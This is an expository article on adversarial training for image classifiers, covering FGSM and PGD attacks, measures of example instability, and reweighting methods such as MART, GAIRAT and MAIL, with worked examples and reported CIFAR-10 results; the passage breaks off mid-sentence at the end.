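# Adversarial training with the most unstable examples: selecting hard inputs to harden image classifiers

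## Adversarial training and what makes an example unstable

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone tampers with the image. The classifier learns from training images that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it. The usual procedure alters every training image and counts each one equally, which researchers have since questioned. The classifier mislabels some images after a very faint change but labels others correctly under any change the attacker is allowed to make, so treating them differently may help. Whether it helps, and which images should count more, depends partly on what makes an image "unstable", and researchers use several conflicting definitions.

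### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes these errors to the way many small changes add up in a linear model. Such a model scores an input x with a weighted sum, w·x. Shifting each of the n input values by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands. Neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of 0.25 per pixel raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

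The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It stands in for "too small to notice", which is hard to define. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of adversarial examples an ill-posed problem because perceptibility is subjective, and notes that researchers commonly use a norm of the perturbation as a proxy. A budget in the maximum norm limits the change to any single pixel value, while a budget in the Euclidean norm limits the overall length of the change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

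Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear account into an attack that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the classifier's loss, θ its weights and y the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This is exactly the worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε for logistic regression, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the pixels do.

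Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel changed by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

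min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that increases the loss most on each example, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. Standard adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with PGD for every example in every batch and counts all examples equally.

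With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each training step begins by drawing a batch of images and adding random noise to each, within the budget of 8. The program runs the noisy images forward through the network, computes the loss, and uses a backward pass to get the gradient for every pixel. It then moves each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It does this seven times, keeping the weights fixed. Seven moves could change a pixel by 14, so the projection clips any change beyond 8. The program then computes the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and updates the weights once. It discards the attacked images, and the next time the same photograph comes up, it starts a new attack against the changed network.

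Danskin's theorem guarantees that updating the weights at the attacked input reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. They also found that the procedure needs a large network. When trained with PGD, small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted a single class for every input.

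Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, because a stronger one finds failures that a weaker one misses. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any such figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so later work relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, to catch models whose uninformative gradients hide their weaknesses (gradient masking).

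### Why it costs so much

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass, about as much computation as a weight update, so training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, about seven times as long. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* by Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), a smaller network took 3.25 minutes without attacks and 18.73 minutes with ten-step PGD. That is less than six times as long, rather than the eleven expected from the number of passes, presumably because some of the running time is not spent computing gradients.

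Attacking fewer examples is only one way to reduce the computation adversarial training needs. Shafahi and colleagues used each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and trained on the same batch several times in a row. This took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, against 45.8% for full PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used FGSM with a random starting point, so an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. With a well-chosen step size, they got 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups got 50.7% in 69 minutes. But raising the step size to 16/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. A selective method has to outperform these faster methods as well as full PGD.

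In a sense, adversarial training already selects hard inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as hard example mining among all the noisy versions of an image. Random noise mostly has no effect, so the attack searches for the few versions that do. In their control experiment, a network trained on random noise of the same size misclassified at least 86.2% of the FGSM examples, while a somewhat larger network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. This kind of training selects among versions of one image. Reweighting and selective training also select among images, which requires a score.

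### Four measures of hardness and instability

Here, an example is unstable if a small perturbation of the input sharply changes or flips the current model's prediction. A hard example is one that the model often gets wrong, or learns late, during training. Papers tend to conflate the two, and the scores they compute fall into four families.

The most direct measure of an example's instability is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, this is the distance from the point to the decision boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Deep networks have no such formula, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moving to the boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changes. The procedure is greedy, so it may miss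 the smallest perturbation. On a 2015 laptop it took 1.1 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network, six times as long as FGSM, so a single pass over the 50,000 training images would have taken about 15 hours. Hardware is much faster now, but the method still needs several gradient computations per image, and the distances change as the model trains.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the training attack itself to estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary. It counts the fewest PGD steps, κ, needed to produce a misclassified version of the input, then multiplies κ by the step size. An input with a small κ is called "attackable", and one with a large κ "guarded". Training already runs PGD, so counting the steps adds almost no computation.

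Counting the PGD steps needed to flip an image's label is also a crude way to measure its vulnerability. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image on which ordinary PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had still not flipped the label at step 50. A variant with momentum and a better choice of step size flipped it at step 15. By the ordinary PGD step count, this vulnerable image ranked among the safest. With the usual limit of ten steps, every image that survives gets the same score, and Wang and colleagues found vulnerable images in that top group too.

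**Difficulty at the input itself.** Loss, predictive entropy and margin all come from the model's output at one point. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

The logits f_j are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Wang and colleagues use the same difference between probabilities, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and compute it on either the clean or the attacked image. Computing any of these scores on the clean image takes one forward pass. Computing it on the attacked image requires running the whole attack. This adds no computation for a method that already attacks every image, but a method that uses the score to choose which images to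 attack would have to attack them all first.

**Change in the neighbourhood.** The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in the input, over all pairs of points in a small ball around x:

L_x(ε) = sup of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖, for x₁ ≠ x₂ within ε of x

Asante and colleagues argue that measures taken at the input overlook this, and they prove it with a simple construction. Let the true class have logit A − n·t, where t is the distance travelled in some fixed direction, and let the other class have logit 0. At the starting point, the margin is A and the slope is n. A and n can both be arbitrarily large, so a point can look perfectly safe by its margin even though the output around it is arbitrarily steep.

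The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a steep output alone makes a prediction easy to attack. In that construction, the boundary is at a distance of A/n. With A = 1,000 and n = 10, the output is steep, but the attacker still has to move the input 100 units. The danger depends on steepness relative to the prediction's margin, because the prediction cannot flip until the input has moved at least the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but doesn't change any predictions or which attacks succeed.

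Exact computation is infeasible for networks of useful size. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that finding the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP) even for two-layer networks of ReLUs, the standard units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Jordan and Dimakis showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under a common assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a close estimate of the local constant. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues compute upper bounds with semidefinite programs in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), but these programs become intractable at a few hundred ReLUs unless one first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

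Practical methods therefore sample the neighbourhood. Asante and colleagues compare the logits of an image with those of one randomly altered copy, which takes one extra forward pass. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) measure the slope at the input by the length of the gradient of the model's confidence, and the curvature by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. The slope takes one backward pass and the curvature several more. For certain attacks, they found both quantities higher around adversarial examples than around natural images. An attacked input can thus be unstable itself, and a little noise often restores the original label.

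**Record over training.** The remaining family looks at history. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, define the learning stability of an example as the share of epochs in which the model classifies its attacked version correctly:

s(x) = (number of epochs t with a correct prediction on x + δ) / T

where T is the number of epochs in the run. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, add up an example's errors along the training run, which is much the same count turned upside down. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, working with ordinary training, count "forgetting events", the times an example goes from right to wrong.

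Keeping the tally takes little extra computation if one checks an example only when it turns up in a batch, as Toneva and colleagues did, though this misses some events in between. The main drawback is that the full ranking exists only after a complete training run, and Dong and colleagues combined several runs to make theirs more accurate. However, the ranking is reproducible. Forgetting counts from two runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 89.2%, and Dong and colleagues found that the order of examples by learning stability carried over between network architectures and training methods. An example's distance to the current model's decision boundary is less lasting because every weight update moves the boundary.

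An example's training history is related to its margin. Toneva and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.74 between how often the model forgets an example and its average margin at those moments, so the images it forgets most often also tend to be the ones it misclassifies by the widest margin. Dong and colleagues suspect that their unstably learned examples lie close to the decision boundary. Even with a correlation of that size, history and margin can rank many examples differently.

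### Three points and a straight boundary

A small example shows where the measures agree. Lee and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1 and two points at different distances from its boundary, but this example uses three points. The score is z = w·x + b, which is also the distance to the boundary because w has length 1. The model correctly classifies all three points as positive, and they lie 0.2, 0.5 and 3 from the boundary. The attack moves each point 0.4 towards the boundary.

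The point at 0.2 moves to −0.2, which changes its classification. The point at 0.5 moves to 0.1 and narrowly keeps its classification. The point at 3 moves to 2.6.

| Measure | Point at 0.2 | Point at 0.5 | Point at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest move that flips the prediction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Attack steps of 0.08 until it flips (limit: five) | 3 | no flip | no flip |
| Margin at the input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
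| Cross-entropy loss at the input | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Entropy at the input | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Local Lipschitz constant of the score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local Lipschitz constant of the probability, radius 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.064 |

Distance, margin, loss and entropy rank the points in the same order because, on a linear classifier with unit weights, each depends only on z. The step count identifies the point that flips but does not distinguish the near miss at 0.5 from the safe point at 3. The Lipschitz constant of the score is the same for all three points because a linear function is equally steep everywhere. The Lipschitz constant of the probability does rank them, though it barely separates the point that flips from the near miss. The result of a neighbourhood measure can therefore depend heavily on which model output it uses.

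The table omits learning stability because the boundary's current position does not determine it. Suppose that for the first six of ten training epochs, the boundary was elsewhere and the point at 3 was on the wrong side. Its learning stability is then 0.4. The point at 0.5 scores 1 if the model classified it correctly under attack in every epoch. The point at 3 is therefore the harder of the two by its training history, but the more stable by every measure in the table that distinguishes them.

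A budget of ε in the maximum norm lets a perturbation shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if the weights are all of equal size, that sum is about 55. A change of less than 2/255 per value is therefore enough to move the score by 0.4.

The example also shows that the logistic loss favors unstable points even when all points are weighted equally. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the score is 1 minus the probability of the true class. After the attack, this is 0.55 for the point at 0.2 and 0.07 for the point at 3, so the unstable point's gradient is about eight times as large. A reweighting scheme increases this existing difference.

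On a deep network, the orderings differ. Wang and colleagues compared step counts with probabilistic margins on CIFAR-10 and found that images whose predicted label flipped after seven steps had typical margins close to those of images that took nine. Margins also varied widely within each group.

### What a method can do with the ranking

The training loss on n examples can be written with a weight for each:

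(1/n) · Σ ωᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Standard adversarial training sets every ωᵢ to 1 and uses PGD to find every δᵢ. Reweighting changes the ωᵢ. For example, the three points might get weights of 2, 0.8 and 0.2, which still average 1. Training still runs PGD on every example, so reweighting saves no computation and is only worthwhile if it makes the model more robust.

Selective adversarial training attacks only a chosen part of each batch and sets δᵢ to zero for the rest, which still contribute their ordinary loss. With ten-step PGD on a fifth of the batch, training averages 3 forward-and-backward passes per example, compared with 11 for full adversarial training. Ranking the examples adds computation, which can cancel out this reduction if the score takes too long to compute.

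A method can also remove the top-ranked examples, which sets ωᵢ to zero, or soften their labels. Softening keeps the image but trains the model toward less than full confidence in the given class. Lee and colleagues soften labels in proportion to each example's difficulty. These methods usually rank examples by their record over training, while reweighting and selection methods mostly use the current model. This is one reason papers that give opposite advice about "hard" examples do not always contradict each other.

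One view is that the most unstable examples deserve more weight, because a network has limited capacity and should use it where the decision boundary is still unsettled. Another is that attacking only the most unstable examples keeps most or all of the robustness with less computation. A third is that training should limit the model's exposure to its hardest examples, because it can only memorise them, and this contributes to robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The last is that well-tuned uniform training does as well as any of these approaches once the attacks are strong enough.

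## The case for giving the most unstable examples more weight

The argument for weighting starts from how hard attacked images are to fit. Ordinary training can bring a modern network's error on its own training images down to zero. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, which introduced the GAIRAT method, reports that after 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and even the larger ResNet-50 (image networks with 18 and 50 layers) still misclassified many attacked training images. Adding parameters reduced this error only by a small factor, and raising the perturbation budget increased it sharply. At a budget of 16/255, the ResNet-18 could hardly fit even the unaltered images.

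The paper's explanation is a shortage of capacity, meaning how much a network can fit with its parameters and training time. Adversarial training is far more demanding than ordinary training because the network has to keep its answer steady over the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image, rather than only at the image itself.

If capacity is scarce, it matters which images training uses it on. Attacks succeed on images close to the decision boundary, and a small shift of the boundary can stop them. Attacks already fail on images far from the boundary, so more training on those images changes no predictions. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, work on the same principle, since the points nearest the boundary determine where it lies and removing the others does not move it.

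The imbalance grows during training. The GAIRAT paper counted the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each of the 50,000 training images after every epoch of standard adversarial training. The number of images that withstood the attack kept rising and jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 30. From then on, the network already classified most images in each batch correctly under attack, and these images dominated the average loss. The paper attributes robust overfitting to this imbalance.

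The loss already favours unstable points, as the linear example with three points showed, which is an obvious objection to giving them more weight. The paper answers that training on the highest-loss version of every image has a "blocking effect", in which the network learns to avoid high losses and the size of the loss becomes a weaker guide to which images matter. This can only be a partial explanation, since the gradients in the linear example still differed eightfold after the attack.

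Scarce capacity and overfitting are also in tension as explanations. A network short of capacity should underfit, whereas robust overfitting affects networks that fit their training images too closely. In the GAIRAT paper's experiments, a small convolutional network overfitted less than the ResNet-18. GAIRAT also raised the error on attacked training images while lowering it on attacked test images, which looks more like regularisation than like freeing capacity to fit more of the data.

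### Earlier work on hard examples

Researchers in object detection had been focusing training on hard examples for years. A detector examines many candidate regions in each photograph, and most are plain background that it rejects easily. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) automatically selects the regions with the highest current loss during training. Together with other advances, this brought mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, to 78.9% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark and 76.3% on the 2012 edition. The benefit grew as datasets became larger and more difficult.

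The analogy with adversarial training is imperfect. A detector loses little by skipping most background regions, because they are plentiful and much alike. But a classifier may withstand attacks on an image only because it keeps training on that image, so skipping it could make the classifier vulnerable there again.

The other ancestor is stability training, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2016. It adds a penalty whenever a network's output on a slightly noisy copy of an image differs from its output on the original. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, replaces the noise with an attack:

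CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. TRADES applies the same λ to every image.

### MART: more regularisation for misclassified images

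In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether all images need this treatment equally. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and used it to pick two sets of training images: the 13% it misclassified without any attack, and an equally large set it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, treating one set differently each time, and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255.

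Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training drastically reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified images unattacked reduced it only slightly. Weakening the attack to FGSM made little difference for the misclassified images but reduced robust accuracy somewhat when applied to the correctly classified ones. Adding a KL penalty helped with either set, especially the misclassified one.

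Misclassified images had a large influence on robustness, and the loss applied to them mattered most. However, the experiment did not separate correctly classified images near the boundary from those far from it, and the capacity argument also depends on that distinction.

The resulting method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), starts by counting errors. A correctly classified image counts as one error if the attack changes its label. A misclassified image counts as one error if its attacked version is also wrong, and as another if the attack changes the prediction at all. The reasoning is that the network may be unable to classify such an image correctly, but it can still learn to give a steady answer. Since counts have no useful gradient, MART replaces them with smooth functions. Writing x̂ for the attacked image, its loss is:

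BCE(p(x̂), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x))

BCE(p(x̂), y) = −log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x̂))

The "boosted" cross-entropy (BCE) adds a penalty to the usual loss for giving any single wrong class a high probability. The factor 1 − p_y(x) weights the KL term, and it is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. With λ = 5, the KL term is multiplied by 0.5 for an image with a true-class probability of 0.9, and by 4 for one with a probability of 0.2.

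At each training step, MART attacks the whole batch with PGD, runs the clean and attacked images through the network, and updates the network's weights using the combined loss. Every image keeps its full BCE term, so MART never drops an image from training.

MART changes the classification loss as well as the weighting. In tests on a ResNet-18, removing the factor 1 − p_y(x) lowered robust accuracy, and so did replacing boosted cross-entropy (BCE) with ordinary cross-entropy. Favouring misclassified images therefore explains only part of MART's improvement.

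### GAIRAT: weights from the step count

GAIRAT weights the adversarial loss, so an image with a low weight has little influence on the update. Training runs all K steps of PGD on every image. Before each step, it adds 1 to the image's count κ if the network still classifies the current version correctly. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0. With K = 10, images that the network first misclassifies after the last step and images that it never misclassifies both have κ = 10.

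The weight is:

ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

This λ shifts the curve along the step count and is unrelated to the λ in MART. The paper's main experiment uses λ = 0 and K = 10. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has a weight of (1 + tanh 5)/2, or 0.99995. An image that becomes misclassified after five steps has a weight of (1 + tanh 0)/2 = 0.5. An image with a step count of 10 has a weight of (1 + tanh(−5))/2, or 0.000045. The largest weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the smallest.

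GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum over the batch. Suppose a batch of 128 contains 16 misclassified images, 12 that flip after five steps and 100 with a count of 10:

| Steps until the label flips | Images in the batch | Weight before scaling | Weight scaled to an average of 1 | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.99995 | 5.8 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 27.3% |
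| 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |

The 28 vulnerable images have nearly all the weight. A common measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 25 for this batch, so the update is about as noisy as one from a much smaller batch.

The 100 safe images contribute almost nothing to the update because GAIRAT's basic form has no separate loss on clean images. If the boundary drifts towards one of them, the number of PGD steps needed to misclassify it should fall and its weight should recover. This correction depends on the step count reflecting the drift.

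Early in training, the counts carry little information, so GAIRAT begins with a "burn-in" period of equal weights, which lasted for the first 60 of 120 epochs in the main experiment. The paper doesn't derive the weighting formula and leaves the best choice open. It also reports results for a linear rule, 1 − κ/(K + 1), under which an image with a count of 10 keeps a weight of 0.09. The steep rule gave higher accuracy under PGD. Lowering λ, which moves the drop in weight to an earlier step, raised PGD accuracy further but reduced clean accuracy.

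### MAIL: weights from a continuous margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues kept this general scheme but replaced the step count with their probabilistic margin, PM: the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), sets

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(γ · (PM − β)))

and rescales the weights to an average of 1 over the batch. The weight is one half where PM equals β, and γ controls how quickly it falls as the margin grows. Margins from clean and attacked images gave similar results, with a slight overall advantage for the attacked version, which the main experiments use.

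A training step attacks the batch, computes each attacked image's margin, turns the margins into weights and updates the network. Equal weights apply until the learning rate first drops at epoch 75. MAIL-AT, the version based on standard adversarial training, minimises

−Σ ωᵢ · log p_y(xᵢ + δᵢ)

while MAIL-TRADES minimises

λ · Σ ωᵢ · KL(p(xᵢ + δᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ)) − Σ log p_y(xᵢ)

with λ = 5. The second sum has no weights, so every image keeps its full clean loss.

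The two versions also use very different settings. MAIL-AT uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. With these values, an image that the attack leaves on the decision boundary (PM = 0) has a weight of 0.007 before scaling, while one pushed deep into a wrong class (PM = −0.9) has a weight of 0.98. MAIL-AT therefore gives more weight to badly misclassified images than to borderline ones, although the usual argument for weighting is about borderline images.

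MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and β = 0, so the weights before scaling lie between 0.12 and 0.88, and no image can count more than about seven times as much as another. In MAIL-AT, the limit is about three million times.

### The accuracy that each paper reported

All results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, which the GAIRAT paper rounds to 0.031. The networks are Wide ResNets, residual networks with extra channels in each layer. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

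| Method | Network | Attack | Standard adversarial training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | WRN-34-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 87.3% / 52.7% | 84.2% / 58.6% |
| GAIRAT | WRN-32-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 86.9% / 52.0% | 85.8% / 57.8% |
| MAIL-AT | WRN-32-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 87.8% / 49.4% | 84.8% / 58.9% |
| MAIL-AT | WRN-32-10 | AutoAttack | 87.8% / 48.5% | 84.8% / 47.1% |
| MAIL-TRADES | WRN-32-10 | AutoAttack | 87.8% / 48.5% | 84.0% / 53.9% |

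The MART and GAIRAT figures under attack come from the best checkpoint, the saved model with the highest robust accuracy. The GAIRAT paper chose that checkpoint using the test images, which somewhat inflates both columns. The advantage was larger at the end of training, with MART at 57.4% against 49.3% and GAIRAT at 53.8% against 46.7%. So both methods reduced robust overfitting, at least as measured by PGD.

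Accuracy under PGD improves by about 6 to 9 percentage points, while clean accuracy falls by 1 to 3 points. MART's best checkpoint also reached 54.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which targets the gap between the true class and its nearest rival, compared with 50.7% for standard training. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that its method defends less well against attacks other than PGD, and in later tests with such attacks it did worse than standard training.

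The MAIL results show how much the choice of attack matters. MAIL-AT has the largest advantage in the table under PGD but a small disadvantage under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES beats standard training under AutoAttack, but the fairer comparison is with unweighted TRADES, which reached 53.4%. MAIL-TRADES improves on that by 0.5 points, which is close to the variation between runs, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

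The weights helped more on a ResNet-18, where MAIL-TRADES reached 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.1% for TRADES, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.8%. Raising λ in TRADES also increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so some of that gain may be possible without weighting the examples.

The version of MAIL that does better under AutoAttack therefore uses mild weights and a full clean loss for every image. The two versions differ in both of these features and in the underlying training method, so the experiments can't show which feature matters.

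### Correct labels and a reliable measure

The capacity argument assumes that the labels are correct. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good classifier will get it "wrong" without any attack. The image's step count is then 0, so GAIRAT gives the highest possible weight to a label that the network should ignore. In the batch above, one such image would hold 4.5% of the total weight instead of 0.8%.

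The GAIRAT paper recognises the problem and suggests that misclassified images far beyond the boundary could be discarded as outliers, but its method ignores outliers and gives all misclassified images large weights. MART is less vulnerable because it puts the extra weight on the stability term, which does not use the label. Its BCE term still trains on the wrong label, but with no more weight than on any other image.

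*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives extreme outliers less weight. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, removing this weighting reduced robustness to random perturbations from 67.1% to 64.0% at one perturbation scale. It is therefore far from obvious that extreme cases should get extra weight, as they do in GAIRAT and MAIL. However, the outliers in this method are perturbed inputs drawn at random from a distribution that favours successful attacks, so the result does not directly show how to treat mislabelled photographs.

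The argument also holds only if the measure of instability tracks true vulnerability. The image described earlier, on which ordinary PGD stalled, is vulnerable, but GAIRAT would multiply its loss by 0.000045 before scaling, so it would have almost no effect on training.

Even a careful count of PGD steps measures vulnerability to only one attack. If another attack, such as CW, changes the classifier's predictions on images that withstand PGD, weighting by the count will give those images too little weight.

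### Whether more weight produces a wider margin

Even with correct labels and a perfect ranking, giving the most unstable images extra weight helps only if it makes them more robust. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, checked this by plotting the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. Standard adversarial training produced two groups, one with wide margins and one with narrow margins. GAIRAT, MAIL and similar methods produced a single sharp peak near zero, because they had narrowed the margins of the easy images without widening those of the hard ones.

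A simplified calculation in the paper helps explain why. Suppose training could move an image's logits freely, starting from zero, with K classes and a weight w on the cross-entropy loss. After a long training time t, the margin grows roughly as

log(K · w · t)

Because of the logarithm, multiplying a hard image's weight by ten adds only about 2.3 to its margin, while dividing an easy image's weight by 22,000 takes about 10 off the margin it would otherwise reach. The calculation leaves out the attack and the effect of all images sharing one network, so the exact numbers don't carry over. It still shows why large weights raise the margins of hard images only slightly, while very small weights can greatly reduce the margins of easy ones.

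Kanai and colleagues still give hard images special treatment, but they change the loss instead of the weight. Their method, SOVR, keeps cross-entropy for images with wide margins and switches to a one-versus-the-rest loss for those with narrow margins:

−z_y + Σ over k of log(1 + exp(z_k))

Here z_k is the logit for class k. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it pushes the true class's logit up and every other logit down. In the same simplified setting, the margin grows roughly as 2 · log(w · t), so it eventually becomes twice as wide as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In the paper's experiments, SOVR did better under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, MART, GAIRAT and MAIL. This is some of the best evidence for concentrating on unstable images, but it is also evidence against doing so by multiplying their cross-entropy loss.

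### Newer ways to choose the weights

Most later methods still treat images unequally but change how they choose which images get more influence. Like MART, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) regularises vulnerable images more strongly, and it derives its rule from an upper bound on the robust error. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) bases its weights on how inherently vulnerable the clean images are, after finding that earlier reweighting methods gave little robustness against stronger attacks. Other methods select hard examples for a different purpose. For example, *Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) augments them to make robustness fairer.

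Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, use a second network to set the weights. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large, robust teacher network on attacked images. A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. An attack that fools the student may barely affect the teacher, whose prediction then stays nearly certain. Lee and Chung found that training on many such predictions led to robust overfitting.

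The SAAD method multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image. An image gets more weight if the attack also makes the teacher uncertain, regardless of how close the image is to the student's decision boundary. The distillation loss already uses the teacher's output, so the weight takes almost no extra computation.

SAAD trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 to 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, using a teacher that scores 73.7% under the same attack. The underlying distillation method without the example weights reached 44.9%, and standard adversarial training without a teacher reached 40.9%. SAAD's clean accuracy was 84.3%, the same as for standard adversarial training.

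The improvement depends heavily on the teacher. With a teacher whose uncertainty already matched the student's much more closely, SAAD scored 52.7% and the unweighted method scored 52.6%. Choosing a suitable teacher therefore helped more than reweighting the examples for an unsuitable one.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a score for background bias, which is how much a prediction depends on the image's background. On CIFAR-10, setting weights image by image gave 54.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.7% for one weight per class and 53.0% for fixed weights. Scores varied considerably within each class, which explains why class averages lost part of the benefit. The comparison supports weighting images individually, but not ranking them by distance to the decision boundary.

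A different approach limits how unequal the weights can become. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, where the attack alters the numerical representation of the text instead of pixels. Training minimises the worst weighted average loss over all weightings close to equal. High-loss examples get more weight, but the limit prevents a handful of them from completely dominating training, which can happen in GAIRAT.

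AI systems have also begun to devise such rules themselves. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, records one that the model Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote:

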